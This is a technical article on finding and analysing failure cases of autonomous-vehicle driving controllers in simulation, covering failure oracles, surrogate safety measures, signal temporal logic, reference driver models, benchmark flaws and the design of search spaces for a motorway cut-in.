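# Generating and Analysing Failure Cases of Driving Controllers to Assess the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles

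## Driving controllers, operating conditions and the case for looking for failures

An autonomous vehicle drives itself for part or all of a journey. Its driving controller, which engineers also call an autopilot or a driving policy, is the software that reads the vehicle's sensors and operates the steering, throttle and brakes. To learn where a controller fails, engineers mostly use simulation. They put a simulated vehicle into traffic, vary the road, the weather and what other cars do, and search for combinations in which the vehicle crashes or breaks some other requirement. They can then replay each failure, group it with similar ones and look for the cause.

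Ordinary driving supplies too few "corner cases", the rare and risky situations that a controller may handle badly. Shimanuki, Nascimento and colleagues (2025) reviewed 110 studies of these cases in *Navigating the Edge with the State-of-the-Art Insights into Corner Case Identification*. They argue that collecting data on real roads is dangerous, slow and expensive, and still misses many corner cases.

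### What a controller takes in and puts out

A controller's inputs can include camera images, radar, lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses), the vehicle's own speed, a detailed map and a route, according to *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, a survey of learned driving systems by Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026). The output can be a steering angle and a throttle setting. In most recent research it is a trajectory, a path for the next few seconds, which simpler software then follows. Some authors use "controller" only for this simpler software, which is better called the control module.

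A modular controller splits driving into stages. Suppose a car on a motorway starts to drift across from the next lane, ahead of the ego vehicle (the vehicle under test). The perception module turns sensor readings into a list of objects, including a car 15 metres ahead, travelling at 22 metres per second, close to the lane line. The prediction module estimates that this car will be in the ego vehicle's lane within two seconds. The planning module picks a response, such as slowing down to open a gap, and the control module turns that into brake pressure. An engineer can log what each module passes to the next and, after a crash, read the log to see where things went wrong. A mistake in one module does not always affect how the vehicle drives. Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2021), in *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems*, give the example of sudden glare that makes the camera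 miss the vehicle in front for a single frame; the software that tracks objects over time will very likely fill in the missing detection.

Modular designs are often weakest at the interfaces between modules. For instance, engineers may tune perception to score well on object detection, even though the score has little to do with what the planner needs.

An end-to-end controller is a learned model that its developers train as a whole, with good driving as the final objective. In the simplest form, it takes in camera images and outputs steering commands. Most current designs also keep internal maps of occupied space or lists of objects, but they learn these together with the driving. This eases the problem at the interfaces between modules, but Guan and colleagues note that when such a model fails, finding the responsible part can be harder than in a modular system. The model may also have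 learned a shortcut, such as continuing whatever the vehicle was already doing while making little use of the cameras.

### From operating conditions to a fail case

Operating conditions include everything outside the controller that a tester can set. For the car cutting in, these are the number of lanes, road grip, rain, light, the two cars' speeds and starting positions, and any error the tester adds to the sensor readings. A disturbance is a change injected while the vehicle is driving, such as the other car braking hard just after it cuts in or a radar reading dropping out for half a second.

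A vehicle's operational design domain is the set of conditions in which its makers intend it to drive itself. For example, a system might be designed for motorways with separated carriageways, at up to 120 km/h, by day or night, in rain but not in snow. The draft of the first global regulation on automated driving required manufacturers to describe this domain by its geographic limits, road types, speed limits, weather, lighting and other road users, according to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). A UN forum has since adopted the rules, as UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports. The makers of that motorway system would learn little about its driving within its domain from a crash in simulated snow, though the crash might matter a good deal for assessing whether the car notices that it has begun to snow.

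A scenario is a traffic situation and how it unfolds. Zhang and colleagues distinguish three levels of detail. A functional scenario describes the situation in words, such as "a slower car cuts in ahead on a motorway". A logical scenario adds ranges, such as a gap of 5 to 60 metres and a speed of 20 to 30 metres per second for the other car. A concrete scenario fixes every value, so a simulator can run it as a test case.

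In one example, the ego vehicle is travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) on a dry road when another car enters its lane 15 metres ahead at a steady 22 metres per second. The gap shrinks by 8 metres every second, so the cars collide after 1.9 seconds if the ego vehicle doesn't brake. If it brakes at 6 metres per second squared, the gap shrinks by another 8² / (2 × 6) = 5.3 metres before the speeds match. The ego vehicle must therefore start braking before the gap has shrunk by 9.7 metres, which takes 1.2 seconds. A controller that starts braking after half a second avoids the collision with almost 6 metres to spare, but one that waits until the other car is fully in the lane, and so starts after 1.5 seconds, hits it at a relative speed of about 5 metres per second.

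The late-braking run is a fail case. A fail case is a test case in which the controller breaks a stated requirement, stored with every setting so that anyone on the team can run it again. If the gap were 4 metres, no controller could avoid contact by braking at that rate, however fast it reacted. The team has to define failure before any search, including whether such a run should count against the controller.

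### What the tester can influence, and what the tester can see

The cut-in could also come from a recording of a human driver. The tester feeds the recorded sensor data to the controller and compares the trajectory it plans with what the human did. This is an open-loop test, meaning the controller's choices do not affect what it sees next. If it plans to brake too late, the next recorded frame still shows the comfortable gap that the human driver kept. In a closed-loop test, the simulator moves the ego vehicle as the controller commands, so the gap shrinks when the controller brakes late. Open-loop tests need few resources and are repeatable, but they cannot measure accumulating errors, interaction with other road users or recovery from a mistake, as *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out.

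In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) collected scores for seven learned controllers and compared how far each one's planned path lay from the human's with how well it drove in closed-loop simulation. The rank correlation was −0.36. Controllers with smaller errors tended to drive better, but with only seven controllers the correlation is indistinguishable from no relation. The controller with the smallest error drove second worst.

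A newer kind of open-loop score, which checks the planned path for collisions, for leaving the road and for progress along the route, did much better, with a correlation of 0.90 across eight controllers. However, one very cautious controller came third in the open-loop ranking and fifth in the closed-loop one. Wang and colleagues attribute this difference to penalties for driving slowly, but they also say that the scoring protocol behind those eight results counts slow driving separately, so the explanation is shaky. Open-loop tests can screen controllers, but searching for failures requires closed-loop tests, which take hours of computing per controller and rely on a simulator that may itself be wrong.

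Testing methods also differ in how much access they need to the controller. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) calls a system a black box if its inner workings are unknown or too complex to reason about. A black-box tester sets the gap and the speeds, runs the cut-in and sees whether the cars touch. White-box methods use a description of the controller's inner workings and can in principle prove that no failure exists within the conditions they model, but they struggle with anything as large as a modern neural network. A grey-box tester has partial access and might, for example, read the list of objects that the perception module reports. Most searches treat the controller as a black box, even when the people running them own the code. A black-box search can find failures but can't prove that none remain, although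 each further run without one adds some confidence.

### Why driving until something goes wrong is not enough

The obvious alternative to looking for failures is to drive the cars on the road, count incidents and compare the results with those of human drivers. In 2016, Kalra and Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety* how far the cars would have to drive for this comparison.

American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Suppose a fleet drives n miles without a death. If R is the chance of getting through any one mile without a death, the chance of getting through all n is R to the power n. To claim with confidence C that the fleet is no worse than the human rate, that chance has to fall to 1 − C, which gives

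n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R).

With C = 0.95 the numerator is −3.00, and with R = 1 − 0.0000000109 the denominator is −0.0000000109, which gives 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour cover 21.9 million miles a year, so they would need about twelve and a half years.

At the human rate, there would be three deaths on average over 275 million miles, so a fleet that drives that far without a death is probably safer than human drivers. Koopman and Wagner (2016), in *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation*, give the rule that testing should cover at least about three times the distance between crashes. For New York's taxis, which had one death or serious injury per 134 million miles, that means testing for 401 million miles.

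Both figures are lower bounds. A single death along the way raises the 275 million to about 435 million by the same reasoning. Harder questions cost far more, as the results of Kalra and Paddock show:

| What the driving should show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no worse than human, no failures seen (95% confidence) | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
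| Rate known to within 20% (95% confidence) | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20% better than human (95% confidence, 80% chance of detecting it) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Waymo, which runs robotaxis in several American cities, has now driven distances of this order. It reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, with about 3 crashes involving a serious injury or death, compared with the 58 implied by its benchmark for human drivers. This is strong evidence about serious crashes on city streets. It does not settle the question about deaths, because the category combines deaths with serious injuries and the human benchmark excludes freeways. The evidence also came from years of driving without anyone at the wheel, so nobody had it when deciding whether to allow that driving.

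The formula also assumes that the controller never changes, but developers keep updating theirs. In *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026), Bryan Reimer of MIT told Sataua that Waymo's technology may look different today from what it was when the cars drove many of those miles. On a strict reading, every software change resets the count to zero. A hundred cars whose software changes monthly would drive 1.8 million miles on each version, about 1/150 of the miles the calculation requires.

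The strict reading is too harsh. In a post to the System Safety mailing list headed *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, one researcher who reworked the problem objects that the 2016 calculation uses only a car's miles. The researcher argues that nobody builds such a vehicle without other grounds for thinking it safe, so it is better to ask how much the driving adds to them. That seems right, but it mostly shifts the burden of proof. A developer who wants to count old miles towards new software has to show, by some other kind of test, that the change left the rest of the driving intact.

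A driving controller can also have a good average record and still fail repeatedly in a specific situation. On 11 November 2026 the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after three of them entered an active construction closure. The department had restricted the company in May over similar incidents, and Waymo had made corrections, but the regulator still found "recurring incursions by its vehicles into active construction zones", as Paoletto reported in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (2026). According to the company, the closure incident caused no collision or injury, so a crash rate would not have included it.

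Other weaknesses appear under combinations of conditions that road driving and random simulation are both unlikely to reach. *Rigorous Simulation-based Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems*, a 2024 study of four open autopilots, found failures at finely tuned settings of speed and distance, where the controller switches from caution to moving ahead. A large fleet could encounter these settings even though a single car might never do so.

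### Two purposes that need different searches

People look for failure cases to find weaknesses they can repair and to gather evidence about how safe the vehicle is. These two searches differ, which is easy to forget because both use the same simulator.

Corso and colleagues define three tasks formally. Let x be a sequence of disturbances and p(x) how likely it is on the road. Falsification means finding any x that makes the controller fail. Most-likely failure analysis means finding the failing x with the highest p(x). Failure probability estimation means estimating how often the controller fails when each x occurs as often as it does on the road.

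Falsification is very useful for repairing a controller. Even an unlikely cut-in is worth finding if it exposes a fault in the perception module, and a small set of different failures helps more than a large set of near-copies. Falsification alone, however, tends to converge on a single failure, often the most likely or most severe, according to *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024).

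Evidence about safety must also include how likely the failure conditions are in real traffic. Suppose a search runs 1,000 cut-ins and 200 end in a collision. The 20% collision rate reflects the search's bias towards collisions. Suppose also that all 200 have a gap under 10 metres and a closing speed above 8 metres per second, and that traffic recordings put one real cut-in in 50,000 in that region. If the controller never fails outside the region, it crashes in at most one real cut-in in 50,000. The search can't establish that condition because most of its runs were inside the region. A statistical estimate must also cover the conditions outside it and use an accurate p(x).

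*Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) argues for using a single method to estimate the probability of failure and find individual failures, including the most likely one. This is attractive when a trustworthy model of p(x) exists. Early in development there often isn't one, but an engineer doesn't need it to start fixing a controller that brakes too late.

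Engineers first decide what counts as a failure, then choose the conditions and the simulator, and then search for failures. Next they remove duplicates, sort the remaining failures, study how these are spread across conditions, trace them to causes and make repairs. Each repair produces a new controller, which needs a new search. Estimating how often failures would occur on the road makes sense only after these steps, as does putting the results into a safety case, the structured argument that the vehicle is acceptably safe for a stated use.

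## Deciding what counts as a failure

An oracle is the rule that determines whether a test run passed or failed. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a check on the recorded states of the run, such as positions and speeds, with a separate pass or fail for each property under test. Checking only whether the ego vehicle hits anything makes a poor oracle, because a search can produce crashes without revealing a fault in the controller. In the earlier cut-in with a 4-metre gap, for example, no controller could have braked in time.

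In *Using control synthesis to generate corner cases*, Chou, Sahin and colleagues (2018) make the same point about a slow car that cuts in ahead of a fast one. They count a corner case as interesting only if they can prove that some controller could have avoided the violation. To prove this, they compute a controlled invariant set, which contains the states from which some choice of braking or steering keeps the vehicle safe, whatever the other car does within stated limits. They then start tests at the edge of the set, where staying safe is hard but possible. The method works for simple mathematical models of cruise control and lane keeping, but testers usually have to use cruder rules for a full vehicle in traffic.

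### False rejection and false acceptance

Li and colleagues define false rejection as counting a crash as a failure when the test put the ego vehicle in a situation it could not handle within its normal capabilities. In their example, the ego vehicle is on a priority road, crossing an intersection where the side road has a stop sign, and another car runs the sign and causes a crash.

This error is common. Li and colleagues collected results from studies that had re-examined simulated accidents to see who caused them. In one method, which placed other cars at random and moved them at constant speed, those cars caused all 1,109 accidents. Other cars also caused 151 of the 192 accidents found by the tool AV-Fuzzer and 10 of the 31 found by another tool, DriveFuzz. Even with randomly chosen starting positions in a standard benchmark, the ego vehicle was not responsible for 25 of 104 accidents.

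Li and colleagues would keep other cars from breaking traffic rules under unspecified conditions. That seems too strict, because an autonomous vehicle has to share the road with people who run stop signs. If a car that ran a stop sign was visible for three seconds and the ego vehicle had room to stop, the crash still exposes a weakness in the controller. A better test is whether a competent controller could have avoided the crash.

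False acceptance is the opposite error, where the pass criterion is so loose that a controller can pass by luck. Suppose the ego vehicle's starting speed and distance from a traffic light let it drive straight through on green. It passes, but the tester can't tell whether the controller detected the light.

This can happen often in tests of a merge. Suppose the ego vehicle joins a main road while another car approaches the same merge point at the same speed. They collide only if both are within 5 metres of the merge point at the same time, so their starting distances from it must differ by no more than 10 metres. If a tester draws each starting distance at random between 0 and 100 metres, the two differ by more than 10 metres in 0.9² = 81% of tests. A controller that ignores the other car passes all of these tests.

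Li and colleagues call a scenario irrelevant if the ego vehicle can pass without changing its initial speed. A tester can find these scenarios by running each test once with the ego vehicle held at its initial speed, and then set aside the tests it passes.

### What to require of the controller

Collisions are the easiest failures to detect, and a team should log all of them, regardless of fault. Counting only at-fault collisions, those for which the ego vehicle is responsible, removes many false rejections. However, the team then needs a rule for assigning fault, and the available rules often give conflicting results.

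A near miss is a run in which vehicles almost collide. Near misses can reveal when a controller drives badly, even if no collision occurs. However, the tester has to infer the risk of a near miss from a measure, rather than observe it directly like a collision.

Traffic violations matter even without a collision, as when Waymo's cars drove into a construction closure. According to Li and colleagues, most test methods either ignore traffic rules or check simple ones, such as stopping at red lights. Priority at a junction is harder to check because the oracle needs data on what the lanes on the map mean and which vehicle had right of way. Simulators often don't provide this data, so the team has to add it.

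Finally, a controller can satisfy most safety requirements by not moving. One that waits indefinitely at an empty intersection would pass the safety tests but block the traffic behind it. The oracle therefore needs a progress requirement, such as entering the intersection within ten seconds after it clears.

### Measuring a near miss

Surrogate safety measures estimate how close a run came to a collision. One such measure, time to collision, is the time until two vehicles would touch if both kept their current course and speed. For a car directly ahead, this is the gap divided by the closing speed. In the 15-metre cut-in, it is 1.9 seconds.

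The deceleration needed to avoid a crash is the constant braking that would bring the closing speed to zero just as the gap runs out:

required deceleration = (closing speed)² / (2 × gap).

At a closing speed of 10 metres per second, a truck must brake at 100 / 20 = 5 metres per second squared to avoid a crash if the gap is 10 metres, and at 10 metres per second squared if the gap is 5 metres. A truck that can brake at 7 metres per second squared at most could avoid the first crash but not the second. If it starts braking after 0.35 seconds, it can't avoid the first either, because the gap has shrunk to 6.5 metres and the required braking has risen to 7.7 metres per second squared.

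When paths cross, post-encroachment time is often more useful. It is the time between one road user leaving the crossing point and the other reaching it. If a cyclist clears the point 4.0 seconds into the run and the ego vehicle arrives at 4.8 seconds, the post-encroachment time is 0.8 seconds.

Time to collision is infinite when a car follows another at the same speed, so it misses the danger of driving only 3 metres behind. A close cut-in produces a low time to collision before the controller can respond. Using the lowest value in the run as the failure criterion would therefore penalise the controller for the other driver's behaviour. It makes more sense to start measuring after a fixed reaction time.

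### Writing requirements in signal temporal logic

Engineers often write requirements in signal temporal logic, a formal language for conditions on quantities that change over time. A formula joins comparisons such as "gap ≥ 2 metres" using "and", "or" and "not", along with "always", "eventually" and "until", each of which has a time window. *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (Tuncali, Fainekos and colleagues, 2019) uses the logic to write requirements for whole vehicles and for single components. One requirement is that the perception system must correctly classify a road user within one second after the road user becomes visible to the lidar.

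A formula also has a robustness score, which is positive if the run met the requirement and negative if it did not. The size of the score shows how far the run was from the boundary between the two. *Search-based Test-Case Generation by Monitoring Responsibility Safety Rules* (Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and Fainekos, 2020) defines the score through signed distance. For "gap ≥ 2 metres", the score at each moment is the gap minus 2. "Always" and "and" take the lowest of the scores they combine, "eventually" and "or" take the highest, and "not" reverses the sign.

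In the 15-metre cut-in, the two controllers start braking after 0.5 and 1.5 seconds. We can check both against the requirement "always, from 0 to 2 seconds, gap ≥ 2 metres".

| Time (s) | Gap, early braking (m) | Score | Gap, late braking (m) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 13 | 15 | 13 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 9 | 11 | 9 |
| 1.0 | 7.75 | 5.75 | 7 | 5 |
| 1.5 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 2.0 | 5.75 | 3.75 | 0 (contact) | −2 |

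The early run scores 3.75 and the late run −2. These scores are more useful than a pass and a fail, because a search can look for conditions that lower the score before it has found any crash.

The early run's smallest gap, 5.67 metres at 1.83 seconds, falls between two samples, so the samples miss it. If the simulator stops at contact, every crash in this test scores −2, whether the impact speed is 1 metre per second or 20, so the team should record impact speed separately.

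Mixing units causes a subtler problem. Suppose the team adds "and eventually, within the first second, braking ≥ 4 metres per second squared". The late controller doesn't brake at all in that second, so the score for this part is −4, and so is the score for the whole formula. That score reflects the missing braking rather than the collision. Dividing each score by a typical value for its quantity before combining them reduces the problem.

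Formulas are also easy to get wrong. Hekmatnejad and colleagues define a collision as any two objects coming closer than a set distance. But their collision-avoidance formula for an ego vehicle and two other cars joins the conditions for both cars with "and". The ego vehicle violates the formula as printed only if it hits both cars at once. This may be a misprint, but a team that copied it would miss most crashes.

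Legal requirements are harder to translate because they contain exceptions. UN Regulation 157, which covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways, requires a car travelling at 50 km/h to stay at least 1.5 seconds, or 20.8 metres, behind the vehicle in front. If the tester writes "always gap ≥ 20.8 metres", the controller fails whenever someone cuts in closer than that. The regulation allows for this and requires the car to restore the distance "at the next available opportunity", without harsh braking. A better formula is "always, if the gap falls below 20.8 metres, then eventually, within 10 seconds, gap ≥ 20.8 metres". The tester chooses the 10-second limit, and that choice can affect the verdict.

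### Safe-distance rules

One way to decide whether a crash should count against the controller is to check whether the other car left enough room. Humeniuk, Hamdaqa and colleagues (2026), in *Dynasto*, do this in a testing tool that trains a simulated car to provoke crashes on a two-lane motorway. They discard a collision as invalid if any of three things happened before it:

- The other car cut in when the distance was below a safe minimum.
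- The other car braked in front of the ego vehicle, in the same lane, when the distance was below the safe minimum.
- The other car accelerated behind the ego vehicle in the same lane.

All other collisions count as valid failures. For two cars in the same lane, the safe minimum is

d = v_f² / (2b_f) − v_l² / (2b_l) + v_f × t + m,

where v_f and v_l are the speeds of the follower and the leader, b_f and b_l are their maximum decelerations, t is the follower's reaction time and m is a margin. Suppose the follower drives at 25 metres per second and the leader at 20. Humeniuk and colleagues set both decelerations to 5 metres per second squared, the reaction time to 0.2 seconds and the margin to 5 metres. The result is 62.5 − 40 + 5 + 5 = 32.5 metres. If the other car cuts in 35 metres ahead and the ego vehicle hits it, the failure is valid as long as neither of the other two rules applies. At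 30 metres it is invalid.

The rule is quick to apply and easy to check, but it can leave a lot of bad driving uncounted. In the earlier cut-in, at 30 and 22 metres per second, the safe minimum is 52.6 metres. The late-braking controller crashed after a 15-metre cut-in, so the rule would discard its fail case, even though a half-second reaction time was enough to avoid the crash. The minimum is so large because the formula allows for the leader braking to a standstill. If the leader holds its speed, an ego vehicle with the same reaction time and brakes needs only 8 × 0.2 + 8² / 10 = 8 metres, or 13 with the margin. The smaller figure would probably be enough for cut-ins, because the rule on braking already covers a leader that cuts in close and then brakes hard.

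The rule on acceleration has a similar gap because, as written, it applies to any moment before the collision. If the ego vehicle swerves in front of a faster car that is speeding up, and that car hits it from behind, the rule discards the crash even though the ego vehicle caused it.

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) also starts from safe distances but puts more weight on how each driver responds. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) introduced it as a mathematical interpretation of the legal duty of care. Drivers must guard against reasonable worst cases, but not every conceivable one, since that would make driving impossible. Once the distance becomes unsafe, the ego vehicle must keep its acceleration within a limit for a short response time, then brake at no less than a minimum rate until the distance is safe again. *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward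 Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019) uses RSS to assign responsibility for simulated crashes to any driver who did not respond properly when the situation became unsafe. A controller that does nothing after a close cut-in is therefore at fault, even if the other driver is too. Under RSS, however, a controller that could have anticipated the cut-in and slowed down earlier is not at fault for failing to do so, provided it kept a safe distance until then.

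### Reference models of a competent driver

A reference model is a simulated driver that the tester puts in the ego vehicle's place. The other car repeats its recorded movements exactly. If the reference driver avoids the crash, the failure counts against the controller.

UNECE includes both a fixed rule and two reference models in Regulation 157. Under the fixed rule, the system must avoid a car that cuts in at a steady, lower speed if that car's sideways movement was visible for at least 0.72 seconds and

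time to collision > closing speed / (2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds.

The threshold corresponds to a driver who brakes at 6 metres per second squared after 0.35 seconds, and *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) uses the same reference model. At a closing speed of 8 metres per second, the threshold is 1.02 seconds, or a gap of 8.1 metres. The 15-metre crash now counts as a failure and the 4-metre one doesn't, which seems right.

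The regulation has two driver models for deciding whether a competent and careful human could have prevented a crash. In both, the simulated driver can only brake. In the first, the driver starts to notice a cut-in when the centre of the other car is more than 0.375 metres from the middle of its lane. The driver takes 0.4 seconds to recognise the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking, then reaches a deceleration of 7.6 metres per second squared after a further 0.6 seconds. The driver brakes only if the time to collision is under 2 seconds.

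The second, called the fuzzy safety model, brakes in proportion to the danger. It uses two scores from 0 to 1, one for whether the ego vehicle could stop if the other car braked hard and one for whether a crash is imminent. If only the first score is above zero, the model brakes at up to 4 metres per second squared. As the second score rises to 1, braking increases to 6. With the ego vehicle at 30 metres per second, the other car at 22 and no braking yet, the second score is 0 at any gap above 14 metres and 1 below 11.3 metres. At 12 metres it is 0.75, so the model brakes at 4 + 0.75 × 2 = 5.5 metres per second squared, after a delay of 0.75 seconds.

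*Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2024) tests whether these two models drive like competent people, using 38 real near-crashes in which another car cut in. The researchers replaced the human driver's braking in each recording with the model's response. The first model generally braked later than the humans had and crashed in three of the 38. The second generally braked much earlier, perhaps because it overreacts to small sideways movements.

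The comparison is a little unfair to the first model, because Olleja and colleagues used only near-crashes, in which the human drivers had by definition avoided a crash. They also left out distracted drivers and those who had steered to avoid the other car. The three crashes therefore don't show that the model is worse than an average driver, but the model would still label as unpreventable some crashes that attentive people avoided, so a controller could fail in the same way and be excused. The second model carries the opposite risk of blaming a controller for not braking at a stage when most careful drivers wouldn't have braked either.

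The choice of reference driver model affects many verdicts. In *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles*, Xiao, Yan and colleagues (2026) took collisions from several scenario generators, including their own, CARS, and calculated the share that each reference driver would have avoided. The reference drivers were the fuzzy model, a Japanese careful-driver model similar to the regulation's first one, and a driver that follows RSS.

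| Generator | Fuzzy model | Japanese model | RSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| STRIVE | 7.3% | 5.8% | 6.1% |
| SafeSim | 44.8% | 44.8% | 44.8% |
| Bezier-CAT | 21.1% | 36.4% | 15.0% |
| CARS | 88.7% | 79.7% | 97.1% |

All three reference drivers would have avoided 73.8% of the CARS collisions, and none would have avoided 2.2%. Whether the remaining 24% count as avoidable depends on which reference driver is used. A team should keep these cases and mark them as disputed, since discarding them would hide how much that choice affects the failure count.

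Braking-only models also miss failures that a competent driver would have avoided by steering. Xiao and colleagues found that 88.7% of collisions in city traffic were avoidable under the fuzzy model, compared with 57.5% at roundabouts, and they suggest that braking alone offers fewer ways to avoid a collision there. Human performance also may not be the right standard for a machine that can react faster. Regulation 157 acknowledges that an automated system may be able to prevent some crashes that a human could not.

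Using a reference driver doesn't show whether the other car moved plausibly, so that needs a separate test. Xiao and colleagues flag any moment when the other car accelerates or brakes at more than 7 metres per second squared, corners at more than 3 metres per second squared, or changes its acceleration too abruptly. On average, Bezier-CAT's cars broke at least one of these limits for 73% of a run, compared with 0.04% for CARS.

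### How a copied criterion misled a benchmark

Bench2Drive is a widely used closed-loop benchmark for end-to-end controllers. Its comfort test, borrowed from another driving benchmark called nuPlan, sets limits on acceleration, turning rate and jerk (how quickly acceleration changes). *Comfortably Stuck* (Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that ordinary driving often failed Bench2Drive's version of the test because of errors in how it was adapted. The limits were meant for data recorded ten times a second, but Bench2Drive's simulator records twenty times a second, and the code did not adjust for this. The code also smoothed the data over too short a period and used the wrong units for angles.

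Bench2Drive also splits each run into one-second segments and reports the share that pass as its comfort score. A stationary car passes every segment, so a controller that gets stuck keeps raising its score. Across eight controllers, the correlation between this score and time spent stationary was 0.97. Correcting the code did not solve the problem, because a car could still gain passing segments by waiting. When Aghajanzadeh and colleagues scored comfort per metre driven, the correlation fell to 0.06.

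The benchmark's software also hid steering failures by sometimes replacing a controller's chosen steering angle with one that pointed towards the next target on the route. When Aghajanzadeh and colleagues switched this off on a ten-route subset, the UniAD controller's driving score fell from 53.4 to 19.8, and the number of routes it completed successfully fell from three to zero. Another controller, VAD, scored almost the same as before. Ten routes is a small sample, but UniAD's drop is hard to attribute to chance.

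They also tested a dummy controller that ignored its sensors, drove at a constant 5 metres per second and steered towards the next target. It scored 48.6 under the original rules, within five points of both real controllers. Any team can check its own oracle this way before starting a search. The criteria are too loose if a parked car or a controller that ignores its sensors passes many of the tests, and too strict if a good reference driver fails many of them.

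## Choosing the conditions to search and the simulator

To search for failures, a tester lists the operating conditions to vary and gives each one a range. These conditions are the parameters of the test. The allowed combinations of their values form the search space, and the search can only find failures within it.

### A search space for the cut-in

Suppose a team tests the motorway cut-in with five parameters, each at ten evenly spaced values.

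| Parameter | Range | Step |
|---|---|---|
| Ego vehicle's speed | 15 to 33 m/s | 2 m/s |
| Other car's speed | 12 to 30 m/s | 2 m/s |
| Gap when the other car crosses the lane line | 5 to 59 m | 6 m |
| Duration of the lane change | 2 to 6.5 s | 0.5 s |
| Height of the sun | 0 to 45° | 5° |

The top speed is 120 km/h, the limit of the operational design domain. The other ranges come from traffic recordings or, where there are none, from judgement.

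A grid of every combination of five parameters with ten values each has 100,000 tests. *Generating and Characterizing Scenarios for Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Ghodsi, Hari and colleagues, 2021) reports producing about 240 scenarios an hour on one machine. At that rate, the grid would take 17 days. With twenty values per parameter, it would have 3.2 million tests and take a year and a half. With ten values but two more parameters, it would have 10 million tests and take almost five years. Testers therefore mostly use search algorithms, which choose each test based on earlier results.

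The team can also exclude combinations from which it would learn nothing. In 36 of the 100 pairs of speeds, the other car is faster than the ego vehicle, so the gap grows and the controller doesn't have to respond. In 92 of the remaining 640 combinations of speeds and gap, the gap is too small under the fixed rule in Regulation 157. Excluding these too leaves 548 combinations, or 54,800 tests once the lane-change times and sun heights are included.

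The team should record the reason for each exclusion, because the reason can stop being true. If someone later lets the other car brake after it cuts in, the 36 excluded pairs of speeds belong in the search space again.

### Starting conditions and disturbances

The road, the sun and the cars' starting positions and speeds are fixed when a run begins, and disturbances are introduced later. Ghodsi and colleagues start each run with ordinary motorway traffic. After three seconds, their software takes over the car nearest to the ego vehicle and, half the time, the second nearest. For the next 3 to 5 seconds, these cars may drive dangerously towards the ego vehicle, within limits on steering and acceleration. The software ran 240 scenarios an hour, and up to 80 of them ended in a crash. The results suggest that an ideal controller could have avoided more than 90% of these crashes by acting about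 two seconds before impact.

Disturbances enlarge the search space much faster than starting conditions do. If the other car can take one of five accelerations every half second, there are 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, ways for it to drive through five seconds. A tester can instead describe the car's braking by when it starts, how hard it is and how long it lasts. Ten values for each give only 1,000 versions, but none in which the car brakes, speeds up and brakes again. Sensor errors can be described in the same way, for example a radar dropout by its start time and length.

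Each disturbance also needs a limit. Without one, the easiest way to cause a crash is to have the other car do something no real car can do.

### What a probability model adds

A probability model p(x) of these combinations lets a team repair the most likely failures first and, later, estimate a failure rate. Ghodsi and colleagues use a simple model like this for the ordinary traffic in their simulations. A car stays in its lane with probability 0.5 and otherwise makes a manoeuvre, which is a lane change 60% of the time and a speed change 40% of the time. This produces varied traffic, but anyone using it to estimate crash rates would have to show that real drivers change lanes that often.

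A common mistake is to treat parameters as independent. Suppose 1% of real cut-ins have a gap under 10 metres and 1% have a closing speed above 8 metres per second. If the two were independent, one cut-in in 10,000 would have both. But if impatient drivers cause many of the close cut-ins, a fifth of all close cut-ins might also have the high closing speed, and the true figure would be one in 500. A controller that fails only in this region would crash twenty times as often as the model predicts. The test results would not reveal the error, because the simulated cut-ins and crashes are the same whether or not the model assumes independence.

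A model can also assign zero probability to an event, such as a stationary car in the fast lane. A search that draws its tests from the model will then never include that event.

### Recorded driving and crash records

Recordings of real traffic are the natural source of ranges and probabilities, and each recorded scene can also serve as a starting point for tests, but they contain few hazards. To add more, Luo, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *ExceptionDrive*, edited hazards into the camera images of nuScenes, a public set of recorded drives. They defined 21 types of hazard, such as a collapsed road surface, and kept 3,181 edited scenes after automatic review. Of the 168 they checked by hand, 163 were sound.

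Seven learned planners produced paths into the hazard in 78% to 92% of the scenes. The test was open-loop, so these are not crash rates, and some planners may have reacted to flaws in the editing. Even so, the planners moved their paths by only 1.3 to 2.2 metres on average when the hazard appeared, which suggests that tests on ordinary recordings had missed a large weakness.

The conditions to search can be drawn from records of real crashes. Parashar and Fan (2026), in *Scenario Generation for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems Using Real-World Failure Records*, used the reports that companies file with NHTSA, the American road safety regulator, when an automated vehicle crashes. They began with 2,295 crashes and dropped those whose description was blacked out, which left 1,911. They then kept only the 235 crashes in which both vehicles were going straight or turning, because their simulator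 could easily reproduce these.

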